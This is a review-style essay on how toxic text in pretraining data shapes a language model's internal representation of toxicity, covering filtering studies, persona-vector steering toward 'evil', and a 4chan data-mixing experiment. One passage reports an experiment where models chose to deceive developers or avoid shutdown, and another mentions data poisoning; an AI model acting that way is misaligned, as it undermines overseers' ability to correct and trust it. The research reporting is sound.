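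The comparison also assumes that toxicity has one direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that the direction found by toxicity probes changes substantially from one layer of a model to the next and becomes somewhat more stable only near the output. Within a layer, it is spread across many dimensions. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found several toxic directions in GPT-2. In some middle layers, the words closest to these directions were mostly obscenities, but in the last layers the closest were single letters and common words such as "the".

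*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports finding no usable direction. The researchers extracted two candidates from activations on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hateful and benign statements about minorities, and removed each from a model's activations to see whether the model would write toxic text. Removing one made the output unintelligible. Removing the other stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still didn't produce toxic text. This is weak evidence that no such direction exists, because a model trained to refuse may avoid toxic text for other reasons. However, the result does suggest that a direction for implicit hostility is harder to isolate than the toy experiment implies.

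Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that overlap is a defect. The toy sequences had no meaning, but toxicity is related to anger, contempt, sex and politics. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a compression network on real text to see what happens when concepts occur together. They took a collection of Wikipedia articles and recorded which of its 10,000 most common words, excluding words such as "the", appeared in each passage. The network had to compress that record and reconstruct it.

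The directions for related words formed clusters, and those for the months formed a circle in calendar order. "Christmas" lay close to "December", so the network was more likely to predict "Christmas" when a passage mentioned December, and this was usually a good guess. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

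If toxicity overlaps with anger for the same reason, the model has learned something true about language. More toxic text would not necessarily separate the two, and might increase the overlap if the added text is angry. Text in which they occur separately, such as angry but civil complaints and calm but hateful essays, should help. An entanglement of 0.5 between toxicity and anger would also be less worrying than the same figure for toxicity and French grammar, but Li and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between these cases.

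### How often a fact has to appear

Facts are easier to count than toxicity and better for testing whether frequency affects directions in real language models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's largest and which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether one simple rule could replace the model's computation across many layers. The rule multiplies the activations for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The result should match the activations from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the same rule works for other musicians, the model represents the relation linearly.

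They edited the activations to test whether the rule captured something the model uses. For example, they used the rule to change the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model predict "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

They then counted how often each subject appeared together with its object in the training data. The counts were exact for two versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, because the institute publishes the data in the order of training. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with its causality score (*r* = 0.82). Scores averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

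The correlation does not prove that frequency is the cause. Common facts may also be simpler, or may appear in more regular sentences, and Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to test this. The thresholds are not strict minimums, because some relations became linear with fewer examples.

The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. After seeing a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Yet the causality score for this relation was 44%. A model can evidently recall a fact without storing it in a form that simple edits can control. If the same holds for toxicity, a model might recognise a rare kind of abuse even though steering fails to stop the model from producing it.

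Merullo and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, using how linear a term's relations were to estimate how often it had appeared in the training data. In tests on kinds of fact they had held back, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Some were far off, such as the estimate for the constellation Boötes, which was 346 times too high. A similar method for toxicity would be valuable, but the published one covers only facts.

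A linear rule that connects thousands of subjects to their objects is also more complicated than a single direction for toxicity. The figure of 1,000 to 4,000 is an average for each pair of names, not an estimate of how many insults a model needs.

### Share or count

Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are counts of joint appearances, and they hold throughout pretraining. OLMo-7B had reliable linear representations of the most common relations after 41 billion tokens, and of others only later. A relation that reached 1,000 joint appearances within 41 billion tokens made up about 50 times as large a share of the text as one that needed 2 trillion tokens. Both became linear at the same count, so the share does not seem to be decisive. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) similarly found that a small, nearly constant number of documents can change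 a model's behaviour, however large the corpus is.

The experiments with invented biographies suggest the opposite. As Gu and colleagues lowered the biographies' share of the text, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew proportionally at first, then exponentially or faster.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar threshold when they replaced the arbitrary facts in the biographies with a general skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page that contained the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. Small models went from failing at the task to mastering it as the collection's share of the mix rose through a narrow range.

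Model size may reconcile the two sets of findings. If a small model has no capacity to spare for a rare subject, as Gu and colleagues suggest, repeating that subject more won't help. Larger models can learn subjects that make up a smaller share of the training data, and this threshold falls with model size as a power law. In a large enough model, most subjects will be above the threshold, and the number of examples then limits learning. Merullo and colleagues' models were mostly larger than Gu and colleagues', which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

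Gu and colleagues also found that, with the biographies' share of the training data unchanged, the model memorised more people in total when they kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often. The repetition of each item therefore mattered as well as the size of the whole category. By analogy, a model may learn more from a limited amount of toxic text that repeats a few forms of abuse than from an equal amount that mentions hundreds of forms once each, but it would miss the forms that were left out.

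The difference between toxic text's share of a corpus and its token count matters considerably to a developer. Suppose 0.6% of a corpus of 2.7 trillion tokens is toxic and a filter removes 90% of the toxic text. The toxic share drops to about 0.06%, but 1.6 billion toxic tokens remain, twice as many as in an unfiltered corpus of 20 billion tokens that is 4% toxic. The model trained on the larger, filtered corpus should represent toxicity more clearly if the count matters most, but less clearly if the share does. In the second case, adding more clean text would make the representation even less clear. None of these experiments varied the share and the count of toxic text separately.

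If clear representation depends on how many times a concept appears, any large web corpus has enough toxic text for a model to represent toxicity as a whole clearly, but may not have enough of particular kinds. Ordinary swear words are almost absent from C4, and a corpus's text in one language may contain a few hundred thousand toxic tokens but only a few dozen uses of a given slur.

### An "evil" direction early in pretraining

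The strongest evidence against the scarcity argument comes from a model's first days of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points during pretraining. It looked for persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits, and covered evil, impolite, sycophantic and humorous.

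To find the "evil" direction, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave the model descriptions of a man called Alex, some malicious and some kind. The model then continued a sentence about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not match the description. The direction, called a persona vector, is the average of the activations for the remaining malicious continuations minus the average for the kind ones. The researchers then added this vector to the model's activations while it continued neutral prompts, and measured how malicious the continuations were.

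The "evil" and impoliteness vectors both worked after roughly 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Impoliteness is closer to what most studies mean by toxicity. The directions may form even sooner, but earlier checkpoints wrote too badly to be tested. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model. Random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated from the same continuations with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

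A model can thus acquire a usable direction for malice very early in training, without anyone labelling examples of it, but it may already have seen many examples by then. If between 0.6% and 4% of the first 13 billion tokens were toxic, the model had seen 78 to 520 million toxic tokens, as well as villains in fiction and crimes in news reports. Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the amount of training but not the composition of the data, so their result does not show what would have happened with less toxic text.

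The early direction was also crude, with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the two are clearly related. But a push of 10 units along the early direction moves the activations only about 3 units along the final one and about 9.5 units perpendicular to it. Vectors from later copies generally had a stronger effect on the finished model. Cruelty for its own sake also became more common in the malicious continuations as training progressed, whereas harm as a means to an end was common throughout.

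A direction with a low cosine can still be a good one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted "evil" vectors from the fully pretrained model using dialogues and, separately, short stories instead of descriptions of Alex. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more malicious in all three formats. Evil may have a range of related directions that bring out different sides of it, rather than a single correct one.

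The experiment is limited evidence about detoxification. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model towards evil, which is a different task from removing toxicity without damage. For OLMo-3, they typically added a vector half as long as the average activation, which raised the fully pretrained model's average evil score from under 2 to about 14 out of 100. They checked that most of the text remained coherent, but they did not measure damage to other abilities or how much the evil vector overlaps with a wide range of other concepts. The "evil" and "impolite" vectors developed in parallel, which suggests that they may be entangled.

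The result was also weaker in Apertus-8B, another open model. An "evil" vector from its earliest available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, already worked on that checkpoint. But "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion in pretraining, had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy worked better on it.

Humour is an exception. The web is full of jokes, yet in OLMo-3 the "humorous" direction barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour requires language skills the model was still acquiring, whereas evil is both simple and common online, though they did not count how often either occurs. If they are right, a concept's difficulty matters as well as its frequency, and models may also be late to represent implicit hostility, which often depends on irony or shared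 background knowledge.

### What it means to lack a representation

A model trained on ordinary web text is very unlikely to lack a representation of toxicity in the literal sense. It would have to have no information about toxicity at all, as the network that dropped one concept out of five had none about that concept. Even the model that Li and colleagues trained only on C4 wrote less toxic continuations on one of their two test sets when instructed to, so it had some information about what to avoid. A model may represent toxicity even when a researcher fails to find a direction for it, as the stars and constellations illustrate. And a model can produce toxic text without a clear direction for toxicity, because it only has to predict which words tend to follow an insult.

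A model may instead have a coarse representation, like OLMo-3's early "evil" direction, that separates obvious cruelty from kindness but little else. A probe on such a model would classify blatant insults well but borderline cases poorly. Further training on any varied text might sharpen the representation, since OLMo-3's directions kept improving even though no one changed the data to improve them.

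Overlap is harder to detect because a probe can score well despite it. If every toxic sentence in the test is angry and every harmless one is calm, a probe that has found the direction for anger will appear to detect toxicity very well. To expose the overlap, researchers have to include angry but harmless sentences, or steer the model and check what else changes. Li and colleagues' toy experiment concerns this kind of overlap, but nobody has yet established how much of it in a large model is due to scarce data and how much to a real connection in meaning.

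A model may also represent common kinds of toxicity well and rare kinds barely at all. An average score on a large test set would hide this gap, so each kind of abuse and each language needs its own test. The frequency thresholds make this the most plausible form of the scarcity claim for large models. It also describes the problem that adding more toxic text may do least to fix, unless the added text includes the rare kinds.

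## What changes when toxic text is filtered out before training

Filtering experiments test the scarcity argument on language models. Researchers filter one corpus to different degrees, train a model on each version, and compare what the models write and what they recognise. Filtering still matters to developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing not-safe-for-work content from the pretraining corpus and then training the model separately for safety. But the most detailed public comparison of toxicity filters dates from 2023, and its models are very small by current standards.

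### Recognition and generation at different thresholds

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile and on C4 without its word-list filter. They removed every document whose Perspective API score exceeded a threshold, and trained a new model for each of five thresholds from 0.95 (the most lenient) to 0.3 (the strictest). For C4, they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (scores below 0.06).

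To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled statements from ToxiGen and two other collections of offensive or hateful language, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate. They then tested it on statements it had not seen. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic statement above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. To measure generation, they skipped the extra training and had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times per prompt. They counted the prompts for which Perspective API rated at least one continuation toxic. They also used another set of prompts that mentioned a gender, race or religion.

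The table shows the average percentage change from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The question-answering column, which covers nearly 30 datasets, is for C4 only.

| Filter | C4 kept | C4: recognition | C4: toxic generation | C4: question answering | Pile: recognition | Pile: toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (below 0.06 removed) | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 | – | – |
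| Above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | – | −1.6 | −28.0 |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. A threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by 35% and recognition by 1.8%. Because recognition scores started near 90%, even a small drop meant a much larger proportional rise in errors. Averaged over the tests, the model trained on all of C4 ranked about 11.1% of pairs wrongly, compared with 12.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 15.7% at a threshold of 0.3. The strictest filter therefore increased errors by about 40%.

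Before the test, all the models had trained on 10,000 batches of 128 labelled examples. This did not make up for what the filters had removed, which suggests that the deficit is fairly durable. But even the most heavily filtered model ranked about 84% of pairs correctly, so it could still learn a good deal about toxicity from labels.

Filtering reduced the model's ability to recognize toxic text much more on some datasets than on others. Between no filter and the strictest one, the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, while the score on the last round of DynaHate, which was designed to be difficult for classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. This may be because Perspective API misses most of the implicit hostility in ToxiGen, so a filter that uses it would leave similar text in the corpus that the model could still learn from.

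Models trained on filtered data still generated a lot of toxic text. The model trained on all of C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of harmless prompts and 84.6% of toxic ones. The model trained with the strictest filter did so for 19.8% and 55.0%.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining, because they can curb its generation later by other means. For models meant to identify toxic text, they recommended the inverse filter, which gave the best recognition score on every dataset. Li and colleagues' proposal to include toxic text in the training data extends this reasoning.

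### Whether lost data explains the results

A strict filter also leaves less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain why models got worse at answering questions, but several of their results suggest that it cannot explain why models got worse at recognizing toxic text.

The inverse filter removed 7.8% of C4, more than the 5.1% removed by the toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.9. Yet it improved both recognition and question answering, while the toxicity filter worsened both. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 also improved recognition, by 1.8%. In the Pile, removing computer code and mathematics, 19% of the text, made almost no difference to recognition (+0.2%), but removing the books, only 7%, lowered it by 1.3%. The researchers list a single training length for all their large models, equivalent to about 185 billion tokens. If they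 kept to it, models with smaller corpora trained on as much text as the others, but with more repetition.

The type of text removed therefore matters more than the amount, but toxicity may not be the property that matters. Toxic documents tend to score well for quality, so a toxicity filter also removes well-written prose, which could explain much of the damage to question answering. This is a weaker explanation for why models get worse at recognizing toxic text, though the loss of books may contribute there too.

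The inverse filter's effect is also suspiciously large. Removing the least toxic 7.8% of C4 raised the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%, but toxic generation rose by 15.6%. Removing the most toxic 2.3% did not change toxic generation. The least toxic text may have had some other property that made models politer, or the results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure that variation.

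The results include two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ on Social Bias Frames (91.2 and 93.1). The inverse-filter model scored 93.2 on this test, so its apparent gain almost disappears against the higher baseline. Averaged over all the recognition tests, however, the two baselines differ by only about 0.1 points. The steady decline over five thresholds in two corpora is therefore more convincing than any single figure in the table.

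### What a filtered model predicts badly

Welbl and colleagues examined the side effects of filtering in more detail. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on standard C4, with and without further filtering by Perspective API. Their thresholds were so low that even the most lenient, 0.2, was stricter than any that Longpre and colleagues tried.

These filters also reduced toxic generation. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% without extra filtering to 28% at a threshold of 0.2 and 17% at 0.05. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 63% and 41% at the same thresholds. Human raters also rated the filtered models less toxic.

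But the team got better results with a simpler method, which left the corpus alone and checked the model's output with a separate classifier. The model could make up to four attempts at each continuation. This lowered the shares to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones. Filtering the corpus still helped, since adding the strictest filter to this method lowered the shares to 1% and 8%.

The team also measured how well the models predicted unseen text. Filtering at 0.2 raised the cross-entropy loss from 2.30 to 2.33 on documents that Perspective API rated harmless, and from 2.62 to 3.16 on toxic documents. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, filtering reduced the probability the model gave each correct token by about 3% on average in harmless documents and about 42% in toxic ones. This filter kept 85% of the documents, so lost data is unlikely to explain why the loss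 rose so much more on toxic text.

The strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, harmed the model more broadly. The model trained on the remaining text had a loss of 2.47 on harmless documents, and overall it predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

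Filtering is more or less meant to make models worse at predicting toxic text, but filtered models also seem to be worse at recognizing it. The team trained a toxicity probe on the models' activations. Its F1 score, which combines how many toxic texts a classifier finds with how often the texts it flags are toxic, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one. This supports the findings of Longpre and colleagues and suggests that toxicity was harder to detect from the filtered model's activations.

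Filtering also worsened predictions more for some groups of people than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering increased the loss most for this text. Filtering also made models worse at predicting African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in this dialect less well than tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for English typical of white Americans, and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African American English, so a model has few examples to learn from even without this filtering.

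Welbl and colleagues also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Trying to push the score still lower might mainly teach the model not to mention gay people.

### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

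Such errors start in the training data for toxicity classifiers. Suppose a collection of 10,000 comments has 1,000 toxic ones, and 100 comments mention Muslims. People often direct abuse at minorities, so 60 of those 100 might be toxic. A comment that mentions Muslims is then six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, and a classifier can improve its predictions by treating the word "Muslim" as evidence of toxicity.

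Statisticians call this a spurious correlation, because the word predicts toxicity in the collection without making a comment toxic. The classifier has only 40 harmless comments to learn the difference from. On the web, the word also appears in recipes, obituaries and football reports. If the classifier gives these pages higher toxicity scores because of the word, a filter with a low threshold will delete many of them, and the language model will see less ordinary writing about Muslims.

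Labels for text in dialect are often wrong. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) explains that annotators who don't know African American English often mistake harmless sentences in it for toxic ones. A classifier trained on their labels learns to associate the dialect with toxicity. Adding harmless comments that mention Muslims to the training data would weaken the false association in the first example, but adding comments in African American English would not help unless the annotators understood them.

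Xu and colleagues tested four methods of detoxifying GPT-2 after training, rather than filtering its corpus. All four relied on comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority groups. Some of the increase in both probably arose because the labelled comments did not come from Twitter, but that does not explain why the second figure is twice the first.

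Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. A method called GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared continuations by the original and detoxified models. With prompts in African American English, the detoxified models' continuations more often changed the subject or were badly written.

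These biases persist. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters on Common Crawl sentences that at least one of them had flagged. Google's word list for C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often, because it has no terms for transgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This is not a general error rate for filters, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

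The loss of harmless text about minorities may matter as much to the scarcity argument as the loss of toxic text. To recognise hostility towards a group, a model needs examples of non-hostile writing about that group. A filter that deletes half the harmless pages about a group but only a quarter of the implicitly hateful ones would make the remaining training text about that group more hostile.

### Why filtering can work for specialised knowledge

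Filtering has worked well for another purpose, which is to keep models from learning specialised biology that could help someone cause serious harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject. Their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology, and in one test they did no better than guessing. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

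The effect was also hard to undo. The team tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles soon weakened those safeguards, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

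O'Brien and colleagues proposed an explanation for the contrast with toxicity. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model that was not trained on the relevant documents is unlikely to infer their contents. Tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests require no precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and what it has learned about arguments, so filtering does little to remove the ability, though it may remove examples that would have helped the model learn what to avoid.

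They tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, Safety Pretraining, which had found that models trained only on the safest text could be easier to manipulate. One model was trained on a corpus without toxic and harmful text, and the other on an unfiltered corpus. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, and it was substantially more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt began with examples of compliance.

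This is thin evidence for a general rule, because it comes from two small models and the test measured compliance with harmful requests rather than writing or recognising abuse. The safeguard against hazardous knowledge also had gaps. Filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, and none of the team's defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. The team also noted that 300 million tokens is not much training for a determined attacker, although suitable text might be hard to obtain.

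Knowledge and tendencies are also hard to separate for toxicity. A crude insult is easy to recognise, but to recognise a coded antisemitic phrase, a model has to know what the code means, and only a few documents may explain it. If the hypothesis is right, filtering out those documents should reliably keep the model from learning the code. The model would then be less likely to use the phrase deliberately, but also less likely to notice when someone else did.

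### Evidence from 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examines whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed entire medical documents from the training data for some models and hid only the medical words and passages within documents for others.

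They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models trained with the medical passages hidden refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Most toxicity filters remove whole documents too, so the better result from hiding passages may not apply to them.

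Rathi and Radford argue that toxicity would in any case be harder for a filtered model to recognize than medical content. A model trained without medical terms can refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also appeared in harmless training sentences, so the model has to rely on how they are used. In support of this explanation, probes on the filtered models separated medical from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, where all the vocabulary was unfamiliar.

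If the explanation is right, a model trained on C4 might still learn to avoid the common swear words that Google's list removed, because they would be unusual. This would not help it avoid threats or demeaning generalisations written in everyday language.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that filtering changed how a model behaved when playing the part of an AI assistant, which complicates the claim that filtering does little to change tendencies. They removed most discussion of AI from the training corpus of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then gave the model situations in which an AI could act as its developers intended or misbehave, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Without any post-training, the filtered model chose the bad option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

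Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added artificial documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved well. The model then chose the bad option only 9% of the time. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate was 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the one trained with added good examples. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not predict what a model would do in practice. The filter also removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI along with stories of misbehaviour, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing bad examples.

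In another version of the experiment, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly. They raised the base model's rate of bad choices on matching questions from 45% to 51%. But after all the models received the same post-training, this one chose the bad option less often than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues argue for toxicity.

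Image generators provide indirect evidence about how long the benefits of filtering last. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models produced more unsafe images when more of their training images were unsafe, but still produced some when none were. Further training on only safe images then increased the rate of unsafe output, whatever the original mixture. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, further training on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge. Differences between images and text may explain the contrast, but one would also expect it if filtering prevents a model from learning precise facts more reliably than it prevents a tendency from returning.

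## Adding toxic text to pretraining: the 4chan experiment

Filtering studies examine what a model loses when toxic text is removed from its training corpus, whereas Li and colleagues added toxic text. They started with C4, which Google had already filtered with its word list, and added varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then measured the models' toxicity before and after detoxification. The 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic. After detoxification, however, the models trained on it were less toxic than the model trained without it, and the best results came when it made up about 10% of the training data.

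### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

Every mixture contained the same C4 text, about 20.1 billion tokens. One mixture had nothing else, and in the others 4chan made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens, which would make 4chan's share 22% if the amount of C4 was constant, so the percentages are approximate. The team trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting values, using the design of the open model OLMo-1B. They included the 25% mixture only to be sure of going past the best share, not as a recommendation.

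Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so none could do worse because it had less clean text. The drawback is that models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total. At a 10% share, the 4chan text added about 2.2 billion tokens, which made the total 11% larger than the clean model's.

The posts all came from one board, "Politically Incorrect", or /pol/. Volunteers moderate it very lightly, and much of the discussion concerns elections, race and Jews. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had published 134.5 million posts from the board, dating from June 2016 to November 2019, in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*.

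Li and colleagues treated the posts as almost completely toxic. But Papasavva and colleagues had run Perspective API on them, and only 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The true share is probably higher, since the board's users rely heavily on coded language that Perspective API tends to miss.

Perspective API would therefore classify only about 4% of a mixture with 10% 4chan text as toxic (3.7% from 4chan and 0.5% from C4, as shares of the whole mixture). This is close to the 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues measured in GPT-2's training data, though the comparison is rough because a forum post is much shorter than a web page. Still, the best mixture in the experiment may have contained no more toxic text than some ordinary web corpora. Developers could perhaps get the same benefit by filtering web text less, without adding abusive text.

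### How the added text affected recognition

To test how well each model recognized toxicity, the researchers gave it four worked examples and then asked whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. A statement counted as toxic if human annotators had rated it above 2.5 out of 5. The models' accuracy improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%, consistent with Longpre and colleagues' filtering results.

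General ability hardly changed. Across eight standard tests of reading and reasoning, the model trained without 4chan text averaged 52% and the model trained on 25% 4chan text averaged 51%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The models compared on MMLU had trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the small rise was not due to a larger amount of training text. All the MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

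The team also fitted a toxicity probe to each of the 384 attention heads in the clean model and the 25% model. On average, the probes were slightly more accurate in the 25% model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The 25% model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and the steering method uses only those heads.

A second comparison of the same two models is harder to interpret. The researchers listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. The second list includes "stupid", but also "worst", "Jew" and "Jews", and the count of 11 must include some words of that kind because the list has too few real insults. The 25% model may have learned to recognise abuse, or it may have learned that posts about Jews on /pol/ are usually hostile. In the second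 case, its toxicity direction would have the same fault as the classifiers that treat the names of minorities as evidence of toxicity.

These probing results don't cover the 10% model, which was the easiest to detoxify. Recognition of toxicity was best in the 25% model, but steering worked less well on that model than on the 10% model. A clearer representation of toxicity therefore cannot be the only thing that makes a model easier to steer.

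### Inference-time intervention

The steering method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same lead author. Li, Patel and colleagues wanted to make models answer truthfully when a question invites a common misconception. They had noticed that a model's activations often differed between true and false answers, even when the model gave a false one. In one model, the best probe of a single attention head could tell true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, although the probes for many other heads were little better than chance. Shifting the activations in the best heads raised the share of truthful answers from another model, Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

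To use the method against toxicity, a researcher first fits a probe to every attention head and ranks the heads by the probes' accuracy on statements held back from the fitting. The next step is to choose the best heads and find the toxicity direction in each. Then, whenever the model is about to produce a token, the program changes the output *x* of each chosen head to

*x* + *ασθ*

where *θ* is a vector of length 1 that points away from toxicity, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and *α* is the strength of the intervention. If *σ* is 0.5, a strength of 8 moves the head's output by 4 units. The other heads and the model's weights stay as they were.

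Li and colleagues chose 30 heads in each model and tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12 standard deviations, which they called weak, medium and strong. Even the weak setting is a large shift, since fewer than one value in 10,000 in a bell-shaped distribution lies four or more standard deviations from the average. The method does limited damage at these strengths partly because it shifts fewer than a tenth of the heads.

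Steering inside individual heads also makes overlap between concepts more likely. If the models had 1,024 dimensions and 16 heads per layer, as the researchers report, each head's output had only 64 dimensions. With a very large number of concepts, the worst overlap is then at least about 0.13 by the Welch bound, compared with 0.03 for the model's full width.

### Results for the clean model and the 10% model

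The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API rated the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Lower numbers are better.

| Detoxification | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
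|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
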